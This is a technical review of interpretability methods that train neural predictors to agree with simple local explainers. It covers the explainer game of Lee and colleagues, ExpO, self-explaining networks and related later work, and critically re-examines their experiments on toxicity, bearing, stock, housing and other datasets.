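The Tox21 dataset contains the results of twelve laboratory tests related to toxicity for 7,831 molecules. Between 3.5% and 16% of the results are positive, depending on the test. The predictor is a six-layer graph network, and the explainers are the depth-limited trees described earlier. Lee and colleagues trained on 80% of the molecules and tested on 10%.

They measured accuracy with the AUC, the share of pairs of one positive and one negative molecule in which the positive one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. To measure agreement, they extended the idea to every pair of molecules that the predictor ranks:

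$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[f(M_i) > f(M_j)]\;\mathbb{1}[g_i > g_j]}{\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[f(M_i) > f(M_j)]}$$

Here $g_i$ is an explainer's output for molecule $M_i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The supplement by Lee and colleagues defines two versions. For *neighbourhood agreement*, one tree scores every molecule in its neighbourhood, and the results are averages over neighbourhoods. For *test-set agreement*, the pairs come from the whole test set and $g_i$ comes from the tree centred on $M_i$, so this version checks each tree only at its own centre.

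| | Shared-objective game | Uniform constraint | No game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictor | 0.826 | 0.744 | 0.815 |
| Accuracy of the explainers | 0.824 | 0.742 | 0.818 |
| Test-set agreement | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Neighbourhood agreement | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.735 |

The game has its largest effect on test-set agreement. The trees get 7.8% of the pairs wrong without the game and 3.3% wrong with the shared objective. Neighbourhood agreement improves much less, and the trees still fail on about a quarter of the pairs there. Agreement at the centre is enough for someone who only wants a tree that reproduces the prediction for one molecule, but seeing how the prediction would change for a slightly different molecule requires agreement across the neighbourhood.

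Some of those failures are unavoidable. The formula does not count ties as agreement, and molecules in the same leaf always tie. A neighbourhood of three molecules gets a tree with one split, so at least two of them share a leaf. If the predictor gives all three different scores, agreement cannot exceed 2/3. Lee and colleagues therefore advise using this measure only to compare models.

The uniform constraint gives the best neighbourhood agreement, though only slightly, and lowers accuracy by 0.082 compared with the shared game. Only a tiny fraction of the shared-game predictor's deviations in the training neighbourhoods were large, but the constraint does not allow any large deviations. Lee and colleagues had warned of this loss of accuracy, but they report only one model with this constraint, so we can't tell whether a looser margin would have been a better compromise.

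The local trees predict the labels about as well as the networks they approximate, whereas one ordinary decision tree trained on the labels scores only 0.617. But the local trees cannot replace the networks, because each tree is fitted to a network's outputs around the molecule in question.

### Is the game more accurate?

Lee and colleagues call the shared-game predictor superior in accuracy, but the difference between 0.826 and 0.815 could easily be chance, and they give no error bars. *MoleculeNet* (2017), which introduced the benchmark their data came from, reports three runs of each of its own models. Its graph convolutional network scored 0.829 on Tox21 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and some other models had standard deviations as high as 0.015. If the 2019 networks varied as much as that graph network, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of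 about 0.0085, so a gap of 0.011 would not be unusual. The test set is also small, with about 783 molecules, fewer than 30 of them positive for the rarest label.

Lee and colleagues tried four tree depths, and at each one the game's predictor was also more accurate than the network trained without the game. But that network doesn't depend on tree depth, so all four comparisons presumably use the same baseline run. If that run happened to score low, the game's predictor would come out ahead at every depth. The results are better evidence that the shared game does little harm to accuracy on this task than that it improves it.

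These scores are also hard to compare with other work, because MoleculeNet's version of the data has fewer training molecules and a different test set from the original Tox21 competition. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the original test set, a newly trained graph network scored 0.811 and a random forest scored 0.829, while the winning entry from 2015 had scored 0.846. The difference in data doesn't affect the comparison between the game and its baseline, which used the same data. However, the results on the original test set suggest that more accurate predictors than a graph network were available for the game.

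### Shallower trees

Lee and colleagues then removed up to three levels from the trees in both training and testing. For a neighbourhood of 59 molecules, removing three levels lowers the maximum depth from five to two and the maximum number of leaves from 32 to four.

| Levels removed | Test-set agreement, game | Test-set agreement, no game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.967 | 0.922 |
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.916 |
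| 2 | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.914 |

The smallest trees with the game agree with their predictor better than the largest trees without it. At every depth, agreement is more than 0.04 higher with the game, which is stronger evidence for the game than the difference in accuracy. Smaller trees are also easier to read.

However, the baseline's score falls by only 0.008 when its trees are three levels shallower, so test-set agreement depends little on how detailed the trees are. Even a rough average over similar molecules will usually rank two very different molecules correctly. Neighbourhood agreement would be a harder test of the shallower trees, but Lee and colleagues don't report it for them.

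### Two trees for one molecule

To illustrate the difference, Lee and colleagues picked one molecule and fitted a tree to each predictor over the same neighbourhood. They let the baseline's tree grow until its neighbourhood agreement was comparable to that of the game's tree. The game's tree has four leaves. The baseline's tree is deeper and very lopsided, because each split separates a single molecule from the rest. Lee and colleagues argue that this tree reveals little about the neighbourhood in general, since most of its branches depend on a substructure being absent.

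The game's tree could also be simpler because the game made the predictor worse on these molecules. For one of the twelve tests, which detects damage to the mitochondrial membrane, the leaf probabilities range from 0.096 to 0.185 in the game's tree and from 0.057 to 0.564 in the baseline's. The baseline predictor therefore rates at least one molecule as much more dangerous than its neighbours, and the game's predictor doesn't. The game has removed a correct warning if that molecule is toxic, but only a quirk if it is harmless. The figure doesn't include the true labels, so readers can't tell which is the case.

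### Bearing vibrations

Lee and colleagues cut the NASA bearing data into 200,736 sequences and trained a recurrent network to forecast 20 measurements from the preceding 80. They split the sequences at random, with 85% for training and 10% for testing. The test sequences therefore come from the same recordings as the training sequences, so the results don't show how well the network would do on a new machine.

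*Error* is the root mean square gap between the forecasts and the true measurements. *Deviation* is again the gap between the predictor and each explainer at that explainer's centre. *Variation* is the change in coefficients from one step to the next, measured here for the explainers. The table gives all three in units of 0.01. The last row shows the results for a single linear autoregressive model used everywhere.

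| $\lambda$ | Error, separate | Deviation, separate | Variation, separate | Error, shared | Deviation, shared | Variation, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.136 | 4.197 | 7.341 | 8.136 | 4.197 | 7.341 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 | 7.197 | 8.089 | 4.169 | 7.292 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 | 5.706 | 8.315 | 3.426 | 5.621 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 | 1.177 | 9.314 | 1.116 | 1.068 |
| 100 | 9.794 | 0.186 | 0.144 | 9.807 | 0.182 | 0.132 |
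| Linear model | 9.832 | 0 | 0 | 9.832 | 0 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the network behaves more like the linear model. With separate objectives, $\lambda = 10$ reduces the deviation by 73% and raises the error by 14%. That increase removes 68% of the network's advantage over the linear model, because the network's error was only 1.696 lower to begin with. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reduces the deviation by 18% and removes 10% of the advantage. At $\lambda = 100$ almost none of the advantage is left, so a user could fit the linear model instead and get nearly the same error.

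At $\lambda = 0.1$, both games give a slightly lower error than the network alone, which Lee and colleagues attribute to regularisation. The improvement is 1% or less, and there are again no repeated runs. The deviation also falls by less than 1%, so this setting doesn't make the network noticeably easier to explain.

The two games give nearly the same results, and the choice between them matters less here than the choice of $\lambda$. The shared game has a slightly lower deviation at every positive $\lambda$, even though the separate-objective predictor is penalised for exactly the gap at the centre. Training with separate objectives can be unstable in theory, but it remained stable on these data at $\lambda = 100$.

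### A baseline that is missing

The table compares the game only with the original network and the linear model, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would do as well. One simpler method is to average the outputs of those two models. Because the linear model belongs to the explainer family, giving it weight $w$ in the average reduces the deviation to $1 - w$ times that of the original network. A weight of 18% would match the deviation of the separate-objective game at $\lambda = 1$, and a weight of 73% would match it at $\lambda = 10$.

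| | Error of the game | Highest possible error of the blend | Error of the blend if the models' errors have correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 8.31 | 8.45 | 8.30 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.28 | 9.38 | 9.21 |

This calculation is in neither paper, and it is approximate because it ignores the ridge penalty and the fact that each forecast becomes an input to the next. It shows that the game's results on this task may not be hard to match, but it doesn't show that blending is better.

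The deviations are also hard to compare across networks. At test time, Lee and colleagues fitted the explainers along each network's own forecasts, so networks trained with different $\lambda$ were scored on different inputs. A network may be easier to fit partly because its forecasts are smoother. Scoring all the networks on the true measurements as well would have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the network itself.

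### Wider windows and steadier coefficients

Lee and colleagues also varied the window radius $\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 1$. Wider windows raised the deviation and the error but lowered the variation. The researchers advise users to choose the balance that suits their application.

Part of the fall in variation comes from the larger radius itself rather than from the predictor. With a radius of 19, every window would cover the whole 20-step forecast, so all the explainers would be identical and the variation would be zero even for a completely erratic network. Variation is therefore informative only when comparing models with the same radius, as in the table above.

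The same caution applies to a plot of the coefficients for one forecast. With the game, the coefficients are steady up to about the ninth step, then change and become steady again. Without it, they are unstable, and the explainers rely more on the offset. Lee and colleagues interpret the change as a real shift in the network's behaviour, and the signal does change around that step. But with a radius of 9, the windows for the first ten steps all begin at step 1, and later windows drop the early steps one at a time. The layout of the windows may therefore contribute to the change in the coefficients.

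For the explicit predictor, which outputs its own coefficients, the game reduced the deviation on the bearing data from 6.134 to 4.177 and the variation from 29.756 to 27.533, while the error rose from 8.151 to 8.307. Even with the game, these coefficients vary almost five times as much as those of explainers fitted to the ordinary predictor. The comparison is uneven because the fitted coefficients benefit from overlapping windows, but a user who reads the coefficients directly from the network will still see a much less steady explanation.

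### Share prices

The stock experiment in the 2018 paper used daily prices of companies in the S&P 500 index, converted to percentage changes. There were 15,912 sequences, each with 30 days of input and seven days to forecast. The results for the explicit predictor appeared earlier. For the ordinary predictor, in units of 0.01, they were:

| | Error | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1.557 | 0 |
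| Network with the game | 1.478 | 0.427 |
| Network without the game | 1.472 | 0.571 |

The deviation falls by 25%, and the network keeps 93% of its small advantage over the linear model. Because the windows are too short, this is weaker evidence than the bearing result at $\lambda = 1$, although the numbers look better.

The paper lists a variation of exactly zero for both networks and says that the measure is not meaningful here because of the neighbourhood size. As with the radius of 19 above, the window covers every step wherever it is centred, because it reaches six steps either way and the forecast has only seven. Each forecast effectively has one explainer, so this experiment can't test whether explanations are stable over time.

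### A molecule encoder

The last task uses molecules without labels. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns each molecule into a normal distribution over a list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the molecule from a sample. Lee and colleagues trained one on 1.5 million molecules from the ZINC database, using decision trees to explain the encoder, and tested it on 20,000 others. They measured performance with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a molecule. The values here are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

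| | ELBO with the encoder | ELBO with trees in its place | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the game | −21.5 | −25.1 | 3.98 |
| Without the game | −21.6 | −25.4 | 4.64 |

The game lowers the deviation by 14% without making the encoder worse. The practical gain is smaller, since replacing the encoder with trees lowers the bound on the log-probability by 3.6 with the game and by 3.8 without it. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a drop of 3.6 divides the bound on the probability by about 37, so the trees lose a lot of information in both cases.

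Lee and colleagues also found that most of the substructures the trees use were in side chains, outside the molecule's central framework of rings and the links between them. They had expected this, since changes to the framework usually change a molecule's properties more broadly. The neighbourhoods probably explain much of it too, because they contain only similar molecules, which will often share a framework, so a tree has little besides side chains to split on. The same pattern might well appear for an encoder trained without the game.

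### Agreement and understanding

All these experiments measure agreement with the explainer family used in training, over the same kind of neighbourhood. This fairly tests the main claim that the game brings a predictor closer to a family the user has chosen, but it does not test whether the predictor becomes simpler in any other sense. In the earlier artificial example, training with lines and training with one-split trees gave predictors of very different shapes, so a predictor trained for one family may be no easier to describe with another. Fitting linear explainers to the toxicity predictor would have tested this directly.

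Lee and colleagues say they compared the game only with an unregularised network because there was little existing work on explaining structured data. But there were other ways to smooth a network, including the gradient penalties they cite, and any of these might also have lowered the deviation. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the explainers and how much would come from any method of smoothing.

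No people took part in these experiments, so they did not test whether the explanations help people understand the predictor. Such a test could have given chemists a tree and asked them to predict how the network's output would change if a substructure were removed. The closest evidence is the pair of trees for one molecule, but the researchers themselves judged that the baseline's tree offers less insight. They concede that the bearing signals themselves are not interpretable. Plumb and colleagues did run a user study of their penalty method, which the next section covers.

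In the later doctoral thesis *Building Transparent Models*, Lee (2021) describes its contributions as "mainly methodological and theoretical" and presents the approach as best suited to factual verification, or to cases where people would struggle to judge an explanation, such as models that outperform humans. For verification, agreement between the explainer and the predictor matters more than readability, but someone verifying a model also needs to know how large the worst deviations are. The tables report only averages. Lee and colleagues plot the distribution of deviations only for the toxicity predictor's training neighbourhoods, where the shared game left a few large deviations, and not for new molecules.

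## Putting the explainer inside the training loss

Plumb and colleagues' penalty method, ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), trains a predictor so that linear functions fit it well near each training point. Unlike the experiments with the game, their tests involved people and compared ExpO with other ways of smoothing a network.

### Sample, fit, penalise, differentiate

ExpO minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y_i) + \gamma\, R_i(f)\Big]$$

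where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty $R_i$. One training step works as follows:

1. For each example $x_i$ in the batch, draw $m$ points from a Gaussian centred on $x_i$.
2. Run the predictor on these points.
3. Fit a linear function $\beta^\top x'$ to the outputs by least squares.
4. Take the mean squared error of this fit as $R_i(f)$.
5. Differentiate the whole loss, including the fit in step 3, and adjust the predictor's parameters.

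The sampled points need no labels, because the penalty compares the predictor only with the fitted line.

The penalty could be made faster to compute by using the predictor's gradient at $x_i$ as the explanation, but a gradient describes only an infinitesimal region. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ is a line of slope 1 with a small ripple added. Its gradient is 6 at $x = 0$ and −4 at $x = 0.063$, while a line fitted over a wide interval around either point has a slope close to 1.

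### The same objective as the shared game

If the neighbourhood is the set of sampled points, the explainers are linear functions and the deviation is squared error, then $R_i(f)$ equals the local discrepancy. With $\lambda = \gamma$, ExpO then minimises the objective of the shared-objective game, apart from the constant factor $1/N$. Lee and colleagues had already allowed for continuous neighbourhoods approximated by samples.

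The two methods still seem to differ in step 5. ExpO differentiates through the fit, whereas Lee and colleagues hold the explainers fixed while they change the predictor. Neither paper points out that, for this objective, both procedures give the same gradient. To see why, let $f$ be the list of outputs on the sampled points, $X$ the matrix of those points, and $E(f,\beta) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert f - X\beta\rVert^2$ the error of a linear function with coefficients $\beta$. The least-squares coefficients $\hat\beta$ depend on $f$, so the chain rule gives

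$$\frac{d}{df}\,E\big(f,\hat\beta(f)\big) = \frac{\partial E}{\partial f} + \Big(\frac{\partial \hat\beta}{\partial f}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial E}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=\hat\beta}$$

The first term is the gradient with the explainer held fixed. The second is zero because $\hat\beta$ minimises $E$, so the derivative of $E$ with respect to $\beta$ is zero at $\hat\beta$.

In the separate-objective game, the second term doesn't vanish because the explainer does not minimise the gap at the centre, so that gap can change to first order when $\hat\beta$ changes. Suppose a neighbourhood centred on 1 contains the inputs 1 and 2, with outputs 1 and 4, and the explainer is $\beta x$. Least squares gives $\hat\beta = 1.8$. The table shows how fast each penalty changes as each output rises.

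| Penalty | Explainer | Rate for $f(1)$ | Rate for $f(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | held fixed | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shared objective | refitted | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Separate objectives | held fixed | −1.6 | 0 |
| Separate objectives | refitted | −1.28 | 0.64 |

Differentiating through the fit in the last case would make the predictor a leader that anticipates the explainers' response.

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) covers the general rule under envelope theorems. When the inner and outer problems share an objective, the outer gradient can be computed without differentiating the inner solution. The rule is slightly inaccurate if the explainer is fit by ridge regression but the predictor's penalty omits the ridge term, because the two objectives then differ.

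It also assumes an exact fit. In *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) found that when an iterative algorithm stops short of the minimum, differentiating through it gives a gradient error close to the square of the error from holding the solution fixed. ExpO's approach would therefore have an advantage with explainers that need many small steps to fit, but ordinary least squares can be solved directly.

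The remaining difference is that the equilibrium formulas of Lee and colleagues assume neighbourhoods made up of training points, while ExpO's sampled points are almost never training points. A predictor that could take any value at any point could match the label at $x_i$ exactly and be linear across all the sampled points around it, which would make both its task loss and its penalty zero. ExpO therefore relies on the network being too smooth to have an isolated spike at each training point.

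### Is the earlier method non-differentiable?

In a 2019 workshop version of their paper, Plumb and colleagues described the 2019 work on the game as concurrent and similar to ExpO. In the later version, they draw a sharper contrast, stating that the game's regularisers (its penalties on the predictor) are non-differentiable, so the game needs a "more complex, less efficient bi-level optimization scheme". Whether that is true depends on the explainer family and on which of the two games is meant.

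For linear explainers with squared error, the claim about differentiability is wrong. The workshop version itself contains a formula for the penalty, with averages taken over the neighbourhood:

$$r(f,x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x')^2] - \mathbb{E}[f(x')\,x']^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x'x'^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[f(x')\,x']$$

This is a quadratic function of the predictor's outputs, so it has a gradient everywhere. The same is true of constant explainers and the autoregressive ones in the bearing experiments.

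For trees, the claim is partly right. Suppose a tree with one split has to fit three points with outputs 0, 1 and 2. It can group the middle point with either neighbour, and both choices leave an error of 1/6. Moving the middle output towards either neighbour reduces the error of grouping those two together, so the penalty falls in both directions and has a kink at 1. Away from such ties, the best tree keeps its splits when the outputs change slightly, so the gradient exists. With a greedy algorithm, the penalty can also jump, because a tiny change in the outputs can alter the first split and lead to a worse tree overall.

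"Bi-level" describes a problem in which one minimisation contains another with a different objective. The term fits the separate-objective game, which Lee and colleagues used for the share prices and for part of the bearing experiments, but not the shared-objective game, which they call a standard minimisation problem. ExpO also fits an explainer at every step, and the game isn't clearly less efficient than ExpO. On the bearing data, a single forecast already provides all the outputs in a neighbourhood, whereas ExpO must run the predictor on $m$ extra points for every training example.

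ExpO's main contributions are a practical neighbourhood for ordinary tables of numbers, which requires no knowledge of chemistry or time series, and a much more thorough test.

### Results on tabular data

Plumb and colleagues trained ordinary feed-forward networks 20 times on each of seven regression datasets, with and without ExpO. They then used LIME to explain the networks' predictions on test data. The table gives LIME's average squared error over a neighbourhood and the network's mean squared error. "1D" is a variant that needs less computation, described below. The targets have variance one, so always guessing the average would give a prediction error of about 1.

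| Dataset (features) | LIME error: plain | ExpO | 1D | Prediction error: plain | ExpO | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use (7) | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Housing (11) | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Red wine (11) | 0.0330 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Music (69) | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Song release year (90) | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 |
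| Communities (102) | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

ExpO reduces LIME's error by 28% to 92% on these datasets, and the prediction error hardly changes. (The seventh dataset is so close to linear that all its errors are tiny.) On a medical dataset of 9,104 cases, used to predict death in hospital, LIME's error for the positive class fell from 0.182 to 0.051 and accuracy went from 83.0% to 83.4%. The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than the single runs of the game. But Plumb and colleagues chose the penalty's weight on each dataset by the lowest validation loss, which favored weights that didn't reduce accuracy.

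They also tried two standard regularisers that keep a network's weights small. On the housing data, LIME's error was 0.13 with one and 0.12 with the other, against 0.14 without either. So not every form of regularisation produces the improvement, though a gradient penalty would have been a closer comparison.

The improvement also extends to MAPLE, another linear explainer, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data with an ensemble of trees. On the housing data, ExpO halves MAPLE's error, from 0.066 to 0.033. Plumb and colleagues claim that ExpO improves fidelity by at least 25%, but a few of the gains for MAPLE are smaller. On the music data, for example, MAPLE's error at the explained point falls only from 0.17 to 0.14.

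LIME's error over the neighbourhood is almost the same as its error at the explained point alone. On housing, both are 0.140 without ExpO and 0.057 with it. The test neighbourhood has a width of 0.1, while LIME fits its line over a wider region, so the neighbourhood error mostly measures how far that line is from the predictor's output at the explained point. ExpO samples its training neighbourhoods with a width of 0.5, which worked best in a comparison on housing.

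### How much non-linearity is left?

For one housing example, LIME's explanation of the plain network had eleven non-zero weights after rounding, and its explanation of the ExpO network had seven. The explanation became shorter because the predictor had changed. The weight on the share of lower-status residents went from −0.3 to −0.5, so a user would get different advice from the two networks.

The paper's appendix explains the predictions for five wines with both networks. The weights LIME gives to two of the features are:

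| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Wine 4 | Wine 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, plain network | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Alcohol, ExpO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sulphates, plain network | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Sulphates, ExpO | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With ExpO, all five wines get almost the same explanation, and it fits the network closely. So the network seems to have become nearly linear everywhere on this dataset, and a plain linear model might have worked as well. The main results table doesn't include a linear model for comparison. The bearing network also tended toward linearity under a strong penalty.

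### A user study

Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to raise a house-price prediction by a fixed amount. Participants could change one feature at a time by a fixed step, and they saw a new explanation after each change. The interface showed the plain network and the ExpO network side by side, with the same starting house for both, and each participant completed five rounds. It hid the feature names so nobody could rely on what they knew about houses.

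Some rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because participants clicked at random. The researchers dropped every participant with a round in the top 1% by number of steps, which left 54.

| | Plain network | ExpO | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Price changed more as expected | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The reported p-values are 0.001 for the steps, 0.012 for usefulness and 0.042 for expectation. The last two match a test against an equal three-way split of the answers. If we count only people with a preference, those two values become about 0.01 and 0.02, so the result does not depend on how we treat the undecided.

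The number of steps is harder to interpret, because each step changes a feature by a fixed amount and a steeper predictor would therefore reach the target in fewer steps even with useless explanations. The answers about expectation are more direct evidence about fidelity. One participant said that with the plain network "the predictions seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed". An automatic agent that chose its steps from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO network.

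The study supports the limited claim that more faithful linear explanations help people steer a prediction. It did not test whether people could find a mistake in the predictor or decide when to distrust it. Plumb and colleagues warn that local explanations can artificially inflate trust.

### The cost in high dimensions

Fitting the linear function to $m$ points with $d$ features takes on the order of $d^3 + d^2m$ operations, in addition to the $m$ runs of the predictor. For the penalty to be non-zero, $m$ must be at least $d + 1$, the effective neighbourhood size that Lee and colleagues give for linear functions. Plumb and colleagues incorrectly give the minimum as $d$. The song data has 90 features, so each training example needs at least 91 extra runs of the predictor in every step.

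The one-dimensional variant, ExpO-1D-Fidelity, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature and penalises the error of a line fitted along it. The computation needed for the fit then grows only with $m$, which can be small. On the song data, each training step took half as long. The results are usually somewhat worse than with the full penalty, and on the communities data the prediction error rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

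Varying one feature at a time also misses interactions. The function $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, and linear in $x_2$ when $x_1$ is fixed, so its one-dimensional penalty is zero everywhere. But if both features vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best linear function with an offset leaves a mean squared error of 0.0625. A network trained with the one-dimensional penalty can therefore keep such interactions without being penalized, and a linear explanation will miss them.

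For images, where a linear function of the pixels explains little, Plumb and colleagues use a different penalty, the mean squared difference between the outputs at the sampled points and the output at the centre:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\big(f(x'_j)-f(x)\big)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\big(f(x'_j)-\bar f\,\big)^2}_{\text{discrepancy from a constant}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)^2}_{\text{gap at the centre}}$$

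Here $\bar f$ is the average output over the samples, which is also the best constant explainer. The penalty is therefore the sum of the shared-objective and separate-objective penalties for constant explainers. On handwritten digits, it reduced the instability of saliency maps (pictures of the pixels with the largest gradients) from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%.

### Self-explaining networks and tree regularisation

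Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks build the explanation into the predictor. In the simplest case, a network computes coefficients $\theta(x)$ for each input and predicts $\theta(x)^\top x$, much like the explicit predictor in the 2018 game. A penalty keeps $\theta(x)$ close to the gradient of the prediction. When $x$ is a scalar, the gradient is $\theta(x) + x\,\theta'(x)$, so the penalty is $(x\,\theta'(x))^2$ and discourages coefficients that change quickly. The penalty therefore constrains the coefficients, whereas the game's penalty on the explicit predictor constrained only the value they produced.

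Plumb and colleagues compared the two methods on a breast cancer dataset. They report that the self-explaining network was considerably less accurate than ExpO at its best setting. When they raised ExpO's weight until the accuracies matched, LIME's error was 0.0035 for ExpO and 0.013 for the self-explaining network. But such a network is designed to be explained by its own coefficients, which had an error of only 0.000031. Their instability was 0.0021, against 0.000024 for LIME's explanations of ExpO. Plumb and colleagues call the two sets of numbers generally comparable, but on this one dataset the network's own explanations had about a hundredth of the error of ExpO's and nearly ninety times the instability.

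Tree regularisation, introduced by Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018) in *Beyond Sparsity*, trains a network so that one small decision tree can imitate it over the whole dataset. The penalty is the average number of splits an input passes through before the tree reaches a prediction. This number changes in jumps, so they train a second network to estimate it from the first network's weights and differentiate the estimate. Tree regularisation reduces the size of a tree that already imitates the network, whereas the game reduces the error of trees whose size is fixed. A later version uses domain knowledge to divide the inputs into regions.

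Plumb and colleagues object that this approach does not solve their problem because LIME explains small trees poorly. The objection holds for linear explainers, which cannot match the sudden jumps in a tree's predictions. It would not hold for tree explainers, which could reproduce a small tree exactly.

### Later joint training

Most later work on local surrogates does not change the predictor. For example, Shrestha and colleagues use splines to explain predictors that are already trained, and report 32% lower error on average than other local methods.

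*Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos, 2025) is the closest later relative of ExpO and the game. It uses one linear surrogate for the whole dataset and trains a network to reduce both its task loss and a fidelity loss, the squared gap between its predictions and the surrogate's. At each step, the method computes the gradients of both losses and chooses the weights that make their weighted average shortest. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the fidelity gradient is (0, 2), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the average is (0.8, 0.4). A small step against this direction reduces both losses equally. Training stops when the average has length zero, because no small step can then improve both.

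| Dataset | Linear model | Network alone | Joint training | Squared gap, alone | Squared gap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (error) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Power (error) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| Adult ($F_1$ score) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.000012 |
| MAGIC ($F_1$ score) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

The $F_1$ score measures classification accuracy. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of less than three percentage points, but on MAGIC the score drops by four points, which is half of the network's advantage over the linear model.

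The smallest gaps in the table are doubtful. For Adult, the table lists a spread of 0.004 around a mean of 0.000012, which is impossible for squared gaps over any realistic number of runs. If the means are right, the surrogate's output on MAGIC typically differs from the network's by about 0.005. The surrogate would then classify nearly every case as the network does, so there would be little reason to keep the network.

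Charalampakos and colleagues also trained the surrogate alongside a network whose training did not depend on it. The gap on housing stayed at 0.31, so training the two together does not narrow the gap unless the surrogate influences the predictor. Although the surrogate was global, joint training also reduced LIME's error on housing, from 5.67 to 0.085. Weighting the two losses equally had already reduced it to 0.18, so most of the gain came from the joint objective rather than the adaptive weights.

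*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogate explainers in federated learning, where several data holders train a common model without pooling their data. Each data holder also fits a surrogate to the model, and a penalty pulls the surrogates' explanations towards a consensus. The paper gives a joint objective for the model and the surrogates, but its algorithm updates the model on the task loss alone, so the explanations adapt to the predictor and to one another without the predictor adapting to them. This preserves accuracy, but the method only coordinates explanations and is not a successor to the game between predictor and explainer.

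For large language models, the nearest work concerns explanations that the model writes itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well it helps an outside simulator predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and derives a training objective from this score. An accurate explanation that the model refuses exactly those prompts containing the word "bomb" is useful to an auditor, even though the policy is poor. The score resembles fidelity, with text replacing the simple function and related prompts replacing the neighbourhood. Rewarding only better descriptions would correspond to LIME, whereas the game also requires the model's behaviour to become easier to describe simply.

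*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training made self-explanations more faithful on classification tasks, and that the gains carried over to new tasks and other styles of explanation. Most of the explanations involved only single words, and the study left open whether the explanations help people predict the model's behavior.

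The position paper *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) groups together methods that optimise a predictor for faithful explanations, and warns that an explanation model trained jointly with a predictor often learns to encode the prediction. This is less likely with ExpO, because it fits each linear function to the predictor's outputs from scratch, carrying nothing over from earlier steps.

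No published work appears to have extended the game itself since 2019, or to have trained a language model together with simple local functions fitted to its outputs. The evidence for this is weak because related methods go by many names, including regularisation, distillation and multi-task learning.

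## Games among explainers when the predictor is fixed

Someone who queries a bank's credit model usually cannot retrain it, so only the explanation can change. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, still lists fidelity and stability among the method's problems. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues address stability with a game in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. In their method, LINEX, several explainers play the game and together produce one linear explanation of a fixed predictor.

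### Invariant predictors as equilibria

The idea comes from work on predictors that fail outside their training data. One image network learned to recognise cows from photographs in which most cows stood on grass, and then failed on cows on beaches. *Invariant risk minimisation* is designed to prevent this by using several datasets, called *environments*, collected under different conditions. The goal is a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The resulting optimisation problem is hard to solve directly because it nests one minimisation inside another.

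Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) turned the invariance requirement into a game in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Each environment is a player that controls one classifier. The prediction uses the average of all the classifiers, and each player minimises the error of that average on its own data. They prove that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. This condition lets a player turn the average into any allowed classifier by changing only its own. If no player can reduce its error this way, the average must already be the best allowed classifier in every environment.

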